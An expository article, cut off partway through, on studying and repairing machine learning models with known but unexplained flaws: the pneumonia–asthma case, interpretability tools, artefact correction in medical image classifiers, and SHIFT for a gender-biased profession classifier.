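# Correcting and Studying Machine Learning Models That Are Known to Be Flawed but Not Understood

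## What it means to work on a model known to be flawed but not understood

People who build or use a machine learning model can often list its failures without being able to explain them. An image classifier may mislabel images that have a certain background, a program that plays Go may lose to one odd pattern of moves, and a language model may give bad advice on one kind of question. A failure that researchers can produce on demand and measure is a documented flaw. The model can still be opaque, meaning that nobody can describe its computation in terms that predict its behaviour, even though anyone with a copy can inspect every number in it. Research on interpretability (the study of how models arrive at their outputs), correction and AI safety regularly starts from such models.

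An early case comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a project with several institutions compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team chose logistic regression even though neural networks made the best predictions. Logistic regression is a much simpler method that adds up a weighted score over the patient's attributes and converts the sum to a probability. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, and guessing gives 0.5. The network therefore put about 14 in every 100 such pairs in the wrong order, and logistic regression about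 23.

Its reason came from a rule learner, a program that outputs plain if-then rules. On one of the datasets, it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The rule was true of the data because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the project wanted a model to help decide which patients to admit to hospital, and a model with this rule would keep asthmatics from getting the care that had protected them. Asthma was a spurious feature, a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it.

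The team assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues write that the networks had "certainly" learned it, while Caruana (2017) writes "probably" in the slides *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*. Both claims are inferences from the rule learner's output. The team could have checked directly by running the same patient records through the network twice, first with the asthma entry switched on and then with it off.

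The team could have fixed the asthma pattern by retraining a network without asthmatic patients, deleting the asthma column, or relabelling asthmatic patients as having died, to reflect the care they had needed. It decided against using a network because one that nobody could read might contain other patterns of the same sort. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, which could lead a network to rate pregnancy as protective. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could see the negative weight and change it.

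Knowing that a model fails, knowing why it fails and knowing what else is wrong with it are separate. The pneumonia team had good grounds to believe that its networks underrated the risk to asthmatics. It could explain the pattern in the data by the intensive care that asthmatics received, but could not say which of the network's internal numbers encoded it. The team knew nothing about further flaws, and kept the network away from patients more for that reason than because of the asthma rule.

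Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 attributes for each, and fitted a model that is flexible but still readable:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $y$ is death or survival, $g$ turns a probability into log odds, $\beta_0$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is a curve showing one attribute's contribution, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of attributes. A doctor can look at every curve. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the 1990s researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

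So the fear of further flaws was reasonable. The finding is also a reason not to expect too much of readable models, since the original team had such models and still missed both patterns. The later comparison of accuracy covers only the dataset on which the network's lead over logistic regression had been small, about 0.02.

Correcting the model takes judgement even when the curve is visible. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) edits the asthma term so that asthmatic patients receive an average risk, a conservative choice because one could argue that their risk should be above average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes adding the missing treatment information as a variable and retraining, after which asthma by itself would probably raise the risk. Caruana insists on keeping potentially offending attributes in the model. If someone deletes one and retrains,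 correlated attributes can take up its effect, leaving the error in terms that nobody is checking. He adds that the unedited model would serve a health insurer well, so whether the asthma pattern is a flaw depends on how the model is used.

### What researchers can read and change

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function and passes the new list to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the right answers. After that, the weights stay the same for every input. The list of numbers a layer produces for a given input is its activation. Large language models have billions of weights, and a single activation may hold thousands of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own.

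A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Some properties of the input, or of the model's upcoming behaviour, correspond to a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along that direction, the more strongly the property holds. To find out whether a layer carries a property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers intervene in the model. In ablation, they set a direction or component to zero, or to its average value, and measure the effect on the output. In steering, they add a vector to the activations while the model runs, to push the output in a chosen way.

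A probe can only look for a property that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation of the model under study as a sum of a few vectors out of a large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In the formula, $x$ is the activation, a vector of $N$ numbers; $b$ is a fixed bias vector; each $d_i$ is a direction the SAE has learned; and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that direction in this activation. There are more directions than numbers in the activation ($M > N$), but training pushes nearly all the strengths to zero for any single input, so only a few terms remain. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it by looking at the inputs on which it is strong.

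The name researchers give a feature is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a refusal feature that researchers had found using chat-formatted text. The feature did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text. Steering has a similar weakness, since adding the same vector can have the intended effect on one input and no effect, or an unwanted one, on another.

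Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It alters some or all of the model's weights, but the person doing it need not look at any of them. It therefore counts as a black-box method, meaning one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, or trains it on examples without looking at its internal states. White-box methods read or change the activations or chosen weights. The everyday phrase "black box" is broader. Rudin (2018) observes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people apply it both to functions too complicated for any human to understand and to functions that a company keeps secret. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but its documentation suggests that it would be quite readable if its owner published it.

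### From a documented flaw to a tested repair

Researchers working on such models tend to document the flaw, look for its cause, change the model and then test the change. The pneumonia team never measured the flaw in its networks. It found the cause in the data and listed several possible changes but made none of them, so it had nothing to test. Other teams skip the search for a cause because they can fine-tune on corrected examples without knowing it. How much they lose by skipping this step is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on how they test the change.

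A repaired model should no longer fail on the documented cases or on similar cases that the repairers did not use. It should also keep its other abilities, and any correct behaviour lost because of the repair is called a side effect. An adaptive test, in which someone searches for new failures in the repaired model instead of replaying the old list, is harder to pass. Developers often train a model again after repairing it, so durability also matters, meaning how well a removed behaviour stays away after further, unrelated training. All of this is easier to judge when the truth about the flaw is known, so some researchers train a chosen flaw into a model and call the result a model organism.

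Cost is one reason to repair a flawed model instead of training a new one. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, describe retraining as expensive and liable to introduce other unexpected behaviour. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* points to the massive investment in opaque models and the little effort they require from users.

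The flawed model may also perform much better than any readable substitute at hand. *Learning to model pediatric asthma exacerbation from multiple risk factors* (2026) compares a neural network with a generalised linear model (the family that includes logistic regression) for predicting children's asthma attacks in coastal Virginia. With the same inputs, the linear model's $R^2$, the share of the variation that a model accounts for, was 58 percent lower, and its average error was 44 percent higher. The researchers kept the network as a guide for building simpler models. The comparison is weaker evidence about readable models in general, because a plain linear model is far less flexible than the additive kind in the later pneumonia study.

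Starting again may not remove the flaw. The rule learner, logistic regression and the 2015 additive model all learned the asthma pattern from the pneumonia data. Caruana attributes the flaw to the data and the training signal, and notes that nobody could ethically collect the right data, because that would mean withholding care from asthmatic patients.

### Understand, test or replace

Caruana holds that understanding has to come first. In his slides, he imagines a model trained on a million patients that reaches an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He says it is not safe to use, because a human expert must be able to understand and edit the model beforehand. His argument relies on ordinary test data hiding some flaws. Records held back from the same hospitals contain the same effect of intensive care, so a network that underestimates asthmatics' risk scores well on them, and correcting it may even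 lower the score. Under this policy, however, the 1990s team gave up 0.09 of AUC on one dataset to avoid dangers it could not identify, and a less accurate ranking also sends some patients to the wrong place.

Others would judge a model by its results. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors owe their patients whichever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, opaque or not. Their argument defends the use of opaque models, but the same reasoning extends to repairs. If a corrected model does better in practice, nobody needs to know which weights changed. Much current practice follows this reasoning, and Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that work on aligning AI systems with human intentions still relies on fine-tuning and careful choice of data. But an average can hide a small group that fares badly, as pregnant women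 might have done in the pneumonia case, and a test finds this only if somebody thinks to include that group. The reliability of a repair judged by results therefore depends on how thoroughly people search for failures afterwards.

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would use a readable model from the start rather than choose between understanding an opaque one and testing it. She calls it a myth that this must reduce accuracy, at least for structured data with meaningful attributes, such as age or number of prior arrests. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

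Her best-known comparison is between COMPAS, which has more than 130 input factors, and a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences. The two have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. A program called CORELS found the list by minimising the share of misclassified examples plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each rule. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. But COMPAS is a secret questionnaire score designed by experts, so matching its accuracy is weak evidence about large neural networks.

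Rudin is equally critical of attempts to explain an opaque model with a second, simpler one. An explanation that always matched the original model would be equivalent to it, while one that agrees 90 percent of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases and leaves anyone looking for an error with two models to check. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports her on explanations of single decisions. Users can deduce nothing from such an explanation unless the developer vouches that the model's decision function is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. According to the paper, it is hard to imagine using these methods in auditing or other high-risk settings.

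Rudin's remedy is partly legal. She proposes a mandate that nobody may deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would make organisations report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Either would shift the burden of proof, though someone must still build the alternative, and Rudin admits that this takes expertise, analysts' time and solving hard computational problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts her case but adds that the claim about accuracy needs testing each time. *No silver bullet* makes the more basic objection that interpretable models have no rigorous definition, which would make a mandate hard to enforce. Her argument is strongest for tables of meaningful attributes. For language models, the readable alternative is still experimental. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues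 (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, find that making models more readable reduces their capability, while *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a model built around more than a hundred thousand named concepts.

### What interpretability has to deliver

If a flawed model can't be replaced, the dispute is over whether looking inside it helps enough to justify the effort. Orgad and colleagues propose to judge this by results. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability, and they count only decisions that people would not have made otherwise. By that definition the asthma rule was highly actionable, because people who read it called off a clinical trial of the networks.

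They grade work on how exactly it specifies an action (concreteness) and how well evidence supports the action's usefulness (validation). A remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low on both. They argue that publication standards have not required more. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent of submissions were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

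Researchers often compare an interpretability method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues liken to grading on a curve. They want prompting and fine-tuning as the baselines. That standard is demanding, because prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering language models on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues. Orgad and colleagues also want a white-box repair to work across models and settings without changing unrelated behaviour.

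Orgad and colleagues nevertheless claim more for interpretability than this record supports. They write that alignment cannot be fully established without it, since alignment concerns what a model optimises for and outside tests cannot rule out a hidden mechanism. Outside tests do have this limit, but it does not follow that present white-box methods can overcome it, and the paper itself calls targeted repairs of model components "not yet fully practical". Most of these methods also need access to weights and activations, which the companies with the most powerful models seldom grant to outsiders. David Bau raises a different objection, that nobody can predict which techniques will prove useful, and defends curiosity-driven research. Orgad and colleagues agree that such research has value, and ask only that the field keep track of what it makes possible.

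Lee and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the paper by Orgad and colleagues, ask when an interpretation deserves belief. They treat interpretation as a form of evaluation and set a scientific standard for each use. To repair a known failure, researchers need a claim about its cause that an intervention could prove wrong. To detect a faulty mechanism behind outputs that look correct, they need a reproducible interpretation that holds on new kinds of input. To anticipate failures that nobody has seen yet, they need an explanation that makes predictions.

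Researchers can misinterpret what part of a model does. Suppose a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a gender where English gives none. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. Researchers find a neuron, a single entry in an activation, that causes the masculine form. The model is biased if the neuron responds to the profession, but the neuron is no evidence of bias if it responds to a male referent. A repair based on the wrong interpretation would change the wrong thing. Because the training data fit both interpretations equally well, researchers can decide between them only by testing sentences that separate the two, such as one about a man who is not a doctor.

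Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three. Probes meet the standard for reproducibility but get only a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction. Sparse autoencoders also get a "maybe" for those two but fail on reproducibility. No family gets a clear yes for prediction, which the pneumonia team would have needed to find a rule about pregnancy before anyone thought to look for one.

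## Image classifiers that rely on artefacts

The pneumonia networks had probably picked up a misleading pattern from hospital records. Image classifiers pick up similar patterns from other things in the picture. A photographer's watermark, a ruler beside a mole or ink that a dermatologist drew on the skin can determine the output in place of the object or the lesion. As with the hospital records, the flaw does not show up in test data from the same source, and the classifier fails only when an artefact is missing or appears with another class. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioners' faces and could not answer when he did not see them.

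An early demonstration used PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older kind of classifier built on Fisher vectors. Both recognised horses accurately. To see which pixels mattered, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the output score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. Every pixel $p$ ends up with a share $R_p$ of the score $f(x)$:

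$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

A heatmap displays these shares. The largest shares were on the horse and rider for the neural network, but in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher vector classifier's horse score, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse.

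The neural network also had a flaw, which the researchers missed when they inspected heatmaps by eye. They found it with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which computes heatmaps for a whole class of images and groups the similar ones. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the borders, where software had padded the photographs to make them square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it to identify them.

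Medical image collections contain many such artefacts. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examine skin images from the ISIC archive, a public collection for cancer research. Coloured patches appear in 8,349 of the 17,881 benign cases and in none of the 2,513 malignant ones. A network that learns to treat a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion could miss a melanoma with a patch beside it.

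### The Reveal to Revise cycle

*Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2023) combines the search for artefacts with methods for correcting the network in a cycle. The cycle works on any trained image network whose activations are accessible. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) extends the cycle and automates more of the labelling.

The cycle begins with a search for suspicious explanations. The researchers run SpRAy on the relevance scores of a middle layer instead of the pixels, so that an artefact can form a cluster even if it appears in a different place in each image. They also use concept relevance propagation, which shows the image regions that most affect the prediction through a single unit of the network. This method revealed a flaw that SpRAy had missed in networks that estimate a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. Radiologists place a lead letter "L"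 beside the hand to mark the side of the body. All the hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, so the letter looks larger next to a young child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's size.

Once a person has judged a cluster to be an artefact, its members become the first labelled examples. The researchers then fit a concept vector $h$, the direction in one layer that corresponds to the artefact. The usual method is to train a linear probe for the artefact and use its weights as $h$. An alternative uses the covariance between activations and labels, which for yes-or-no labels is the average activation of the affected images minus the average of the clean ones. According to the 2025 paper, the probe's weights are better for detecting an artefact, while the covariance version is better for correcting the network.

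The concept vector helps to find more affected images. Each image with activation $a(x)$ gets a score:

$$s(x) = h^\top a(x)$$

A person checks the highest-scoring unlabelled images, corrects the labels and refits the concept vector, repeating this until the labels stop changing. For rulers in skin images, ranking by a concept vector from one layer of VGG16, an older image network, had an average precision of 0.93, where 1 means that every image with a ruler ranks above every image without one. Ranking by the best single unit in that layer had an average precision of 0.68.

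The researchers then locate the artefact within each image. They multiply $a(x)$ and $h$ entry by entry, trace the result back to the pixels with LRP, and turn the heatmap into a mask. The mask covers what the network responds to, which may differ from what a person would outline. When the 2025 team put a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view around some lesions, the networks responded only to the border of the circle, and the masks overlapped poorly with the region the team had marked.

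After correcting the network, the researchers retest it on the original test images and on copies with the artefact pasted in. They also measure what share of the relevance still falls on the artefact. Then they search for more suspicious clusters and repeat the cycle until they find none.

### Penalty and projection

One kind of correction penalises the network during fine-tuning for being sensitive to the artefact. The method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), adds a term to the usual training error $L_{\text{class}}$:

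$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \,\lVert \nabla_x L_{\text{class}} \circ M(x) \rVert^2$$

The mask $M(x)$ is 1 on the artefact's pixels and 0 elsewhere. The gradient $\nabla_x L_{\text{class}}$ measures how much the error would change if each pixel changed slightly, and $\circ$ multiplies the mask and gradient pixel by pixel. Training therefore lowers the network's sensitivity to the masked pixels while still rewarding correct answers, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these aims. A $\lambda$ that is too small changes nothing, while one that is too large also makes the network lose valid behaviour. The 2023 experiments used a normalised version because the gradients of deep networks vary a lot.

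A mask does not help with artefacts that cover the whole image, such as a shift in brightness. A variant called RR-ClArC handles these by penalising the model's sensitivity along the concept vector, and it needs only a label for each image.

The other kind of correction, projection, needs no training. While the network runs, it removes the excess activation along the concept vector and passes the rest on to the later layers. The corrected activation is $a' = a - \gamma h$, with $\gamma$ chosen so that the activation along $h$ equals the average for clean images, $m$. Setting $h^\top a' = m$ gives $h^\top a - \gamma\, h^\top h = m$, and solving for $\gamma$ yields:

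$$a' = a - \frac{h^\top a - m}{h^\top h}\, h$$

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one that rises with the irregularity of a lesion's border and one that rises when a ruler is present. Clean images average $(2, 1)$. Rulers mostly accompany malignant lesions, so the fitted vector $h = (0.6, 0.8)$ tilts towards irregular borders. Its length is 1, and $m = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. An image of an irregular lesion with a ruler has activation $a = (4, 7)$, so $h^\top a = 2.4 + 5.6 = 8$. This exceeds $m$ by 6, so the correction subtracts $6h = (3.6, 4.8)$ and leaves $(0.4, 2.2)$.

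The correction removes most of the ruler signal, but also nearly all the evidence of an irregular border. With an untilted vector, $h = (0, 1)$, the clean average along it would be 1 and the result would be $(4, 1)$, which keeps the border evidence intact. The formula also changes clean images. An irregular lesion without a ruler, at $(5, 0)$, has $h^\top a = 3$ and moves to $(4.4, -0.8)$. Pahde and colleagues call this harm to valid features collateral damage. A reactive version of projection limits it by changing only images that meet a condition, such as containing the artefact according to the concept vector. According to the 2025 paper, sparse autoencoders could also help by separating entangled features.

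### Results on medical images

The 2023 experiments used 25,331 images of eight types of skin lesion from the ISIC 2019 dataset and 12,611 hand X-rays sorted into five age groups. The team trained three convolutional networks (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0), which scan an image with small filters. It then corrected the networks' learned reliance on plasters and "L" markers. It also added an artificial artefact, the words "Clever Hans", to 10 percent of the melanoma training images and half of the X-rays in the youngest group. Every method that involved training changed only the networks' last dense layers.

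Correcting for plasters made a modest difference. VGG-16 classified 80.1 percent of the original test images correctly, and 71.5 percent after the team pasted plasters into them. With the RRR penalty, it classified 78.0 and 74.4 percent correctly, and the share of relevance on the plasters fell from 45.5 to 14.3 percent. On the other two networks, the penalty changed accuracy with plasters by 0.3 percentage points or less. The drop in accuracy after pasting is an imperfect measure of a network's reliance on plasters, since a plaster may cover part of the lesion.

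The planted text did far more harm, and the results varied more. On ResNet-18, RRR raised accuracy on skin images with the text from 35.6 to 75.7 percent but lowered accuracy on the original images by 4.7 points. On VGG-16, it raised accuracy on images with the text only from 19.1 to 32.4 percent. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the text was too strong a signal for fine-tuning the last layer to overcome. Projection had almost no effect on any of the three networks.

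EfficientNet improved most with a hybrid method that adds the artefact's direction to the activations of all images during fine-tuning, so that the later layers learn to ignore it. Its accuracy on images with the text rose from 30.2 to 79.4 percent, but the share of relevance on the text did not fall. A heatmap can therefore look as bad after a successful repair as before it.

The team also ran the cycle three times on VGG-16, correcting in turn for skin markings, plasters and rulers. It kept each earlier penalty in place so that the network would not relearn the old artefact. Accuracy rose from 68.7 to 71.8 percent on images with rulers, and by a similar or smaller amount on images with the other two artefacts. Accuracy on the original images stayed close to 80 percent. The team did not find the network using any new artefacts afterwards, but warned that some might appear if more of the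 network were retrained.

The 2025 extension covers four kinds of medical data and newer networks, including a vision transformer (ViT), which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. For the accuracy tests, the researchers added one artefact to each dataset. In ISIC 2019, they added a black circle to 20 percent of the melanoma images. The table gives percent accuracy on skin images, first when they are clean and then when test images of every class have the circle.

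| Correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 / 25 | 87 / 28 | 81 / 27 |
| RRR penalty with exact masks | 82 / 73 | 84 / 51 | 77 / 59 |
| Penalty along the concept vector | 82 / 64 | 86 / 76 | 81 / 31 |
| Projection on all images | 42 / 58 | 82 / 59 | 81 / 30 |
| Reactive projection | 84 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 81 / 30 |

No method is best on all three networks. On VGG16, projecting every image halves accuracy on clean images, so the network does better with the artefact than without it. Reactive projection avoids nearly all of that loss. Automatic masks work about as well as exact ones on VGG16, where RRR reaches 73 percent with either, but on ResNet50 automatic masks give only 43 or 44 percent, compared with 51 percent for exact masks.

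The transformer is the hardest to repair. The penalty along the concept vector brings the transformer's measured sensitivity to that vector down to zero, but accuracy on images with the circle rises by only four points. The most likely explanation is that the vector captured only part of what the network was using.

The results on the other images were similar. The researchers added a timestamp to pictures from inside the digestive tract (HyperKvasir, 10,662 images) and extra brightness to chest X-rays (a 28,878-image subset of CheXpert). VGG16's accuracy fell from 97 to 67 percent when every test picture had a timestamp, and RRR restored it to 96. Extra brightness cut its accuracy on the X-rays from 83 to 53 percent, and the penalty along the concept vector restored it to 82. No method got the transformer above 32 percent accuracy on the X-rays.

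Heart recordings show how average accuracy can hide a flaw. In PTB-XL, a set of 21,837 electrocardiograms, the team added static noise to half of the training recordings from people with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Accuracy was 96 percent on clean test recordings and 94 percent when all of them contained the noise. But with the noise, the network wrongly reported the condition in 43 percent of recordings from people without it. Projection reduced this to 2 percent and RRR only to 32 percent, and neither lowered accuracy on clean recordings.

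### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a simpler method that needs no concept vectors or masks. It assumes that ordinary training already produces usable features of both the object and the artefact, and that the fault lies only in how the last layer weights them. The method keeps the earlier layers and refits the last one, as a logistic regression, on a small set of images in which every combination of class and artefact is equally common. The artefact no longer predicts the class in that set, so relying on it does not help. The method requires knowing which of these images contain the artefact, but not which activations carry it.

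Le and colleagues repeated the method on Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In the training data, 95 percent of the waterbirds appear on water. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 73 to 93 percent, and average accuracy also rose.

The result was less favourable for the skin images. The archive had no pictures of malignant lesions with patches, so the researchers had to paste patches onto images of malignant lesions.

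| Skin images | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64 | 86 |
| Malignant, with patch | 65 | 99 |
| Benign, no patch | 94 | 78 |
| Benign, with patch | 100 | 96 |
| Average | 90 | 87 |

After the repair, the network finds many more cancers and raises more false alarms, but it is less clear that this is because it ignores the patches. Before the repair, its accuracy on malignant lesions was the same with or without a patch, so the pasted patches were hardly misleading it. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the retraining set had equal numbers of each. That change alone would make the network more likely to classify a lesion as malignant.

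Le and colleagues also examined individual units and found that retraining set 96 percent of the last-layer weights to zero and switched off units that responded only to patches. Among the units that kept large weights, some responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. Changing the last layer cannot separate the two signals within such a unit. The evidence comes from activation maps, which the researchers concede may be inaccurate.

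The last layer is also a convenient place to check a repair. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) replaces it with one that uses only a few features per class, so that a person can inspect each one. The paper applies this method to a toxic-comment classifier that other researchers had retrained to stop treating words about religion, nationality or sexuality as signs of toxicity. The retrained classifier treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless, which a test for the original bias alone would have missed. Adding "christianity" to one toxic sentence lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.48, which changed its classification from toxic to non-toxic.

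### Suspected and unsuspected features

All these corrections assume that somebody already suspects the artefact. Without that suspicion, nobody can draw a mask, fit a concept vector, balance the training images or paste the artefact into a test set. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed experiments to test whether explanations can reveal a spurious feature that nobody has thought of.

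The researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs after adding a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to one class. They counted a network as spurious if adding the signal to images it had placed in other classes moved more than 85 percent of them into the chosen class, and as normal if every such figure was below 10 percent. They then tested heatmaps, rankings of the most influential training images, and scores for how much a named concept affects the output.

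When the tag was present, heatmaps from the spurious networks highlighted it, but heatmaps from normal networks often did too, which would raise false alarms. On images without the tag, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps gave no reliable sign of the flaw. Their figures are less clear-cut. For three of the four heatmap methods on hand X-rays, the similarity between heatmaps from spurious and normal networks was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. The heatmaps therefore differed, but someone inspecting a single network has no normal version to compare it with. Blur was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

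A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, gives more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Those who had not been warned about possible spurious signals gave the network that relied on one a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions, and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Among those who had been warned, only the group with concept scores rejected the network, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious features, and proposes a measure for comparing the methods.

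Neither Reveal to Revise paper cites Adebayo and colleagues, but the cycle contains an indirect answer to them. SpRAy compares explanations across a whole dataset, including the affected images, so a person does not have to guess the artefact in advance, only to recognise what the members of an odd cluster have in common. SpRAy revealed the blue padding around aeroplanes after people had missed it in individual heatmaps.

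This works best when the artefact is fairly rare. The static noise was in half of the recordings with hypertrophy, so the affected recordings did not stand out as outliers in their class. For such cases, the 2025 paper sorts each class into a few typical patterns of relevance and has a person inspect all of them. One pattern for hypertrophy consisted of the noisy recordings. Some search methods also miss particular artefacts. Clustering pixel heatmaps did not group the images with rulers, because the rulers were in different places, and the pictures that explain single units did not show the added brightness.

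The 2025 team reports that it detected every artefact it considered, but it had planted some and knew others from earlier work. That is a much easier test than the one Adebayo and colleagues set their participants. The bone-age marker is better evidence because the 2023 team discovered it during the search. The 2025 search also found units that respond to a bluish tint in melanoma images, and a group of benign moles that the network recognised partly by red skin. Colour can be a sign of disease, so a dermatologist would have to judge these features before anyone tried to remove them.

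## A profession classifier that relies on gender

Correcting an image classifier required examples that separated the artefact from the class, or at least labels showing which images contained the artefact. Such examples may not exist. If all the X-rays of one disease come from one hospital and all the X-rays of healthy patients come from another, nothing in the training data separates the disease from the hospital's equipment. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with short professional biographies in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and repaired the classifier by reading through a list of the features it used.

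The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The researchers trained the classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. A classifier that distinguished men from women would therefore also get every training example right. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

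The classifier is a logistic regression added to an existing language model. The language model processes a biography as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers average the activations of a late layer over all the tokens, and the logistic regression predicts the person's profession from that average. They train only the logistic regression on the biographies and keep the language model's weights fixed. They do this with two open models, Pythia-70M, with 70 million weights, and Google's Gemma-2-2B, with about 2 billion.

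On the balanced set, the Pythia classifier got the profession right for 61.9 percent of people. If "professor" is counted as "man" and "nurse" as "woman", it got the gender right for 87.4 percent. For a male nurse or a female professor, the classifier's answer must match either the profession or the gender, but it can't match both. The two figures therefore imply that it matched the gender in about three-quarters of these cases.

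### How SHIFT works

The repair method is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming. It needs sparse autoencoders for many points in the language model. For Pythia, the researchers trained one for the embedding, which first turns each token into a vector, and several for each layer after that. An autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly, so they add the difference back in, which keeps the model's output the same until they remove features.

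They first estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's answer. The effect of a feature with strength $a$ on a biography $x$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

Here $m = -\log C(y \mid x)$, where $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label $y$. The expression $\mathrm{do}(a = 0)$ means rerunning the model with the feature forced to zero and recalculating everything that depends on it. If this lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6, $m$ rises from 0.11 to 0.51 and the effect is about 0.4. A positive effect means the feature was helping the classifier.

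Running the model again for every feature would take too long. A quicker estimate uses the gradient. One backward pass through the network gives the slope of $m$ for all features at once, and multiplying it by the change in strength, $0 - a$, gives an estimate of the effect. The estimate is poor when the relationship is curved. If $m$ is flat around the feature's current strength but climbs steeply as the strength approaches zero, the slope suggests that removing the feature would change almost nothing. Marks and colleagues found that this estimate was too low in the earliest parts of the model. They therefore averaged the slope over $N = 10$ points between zero and the current strength:

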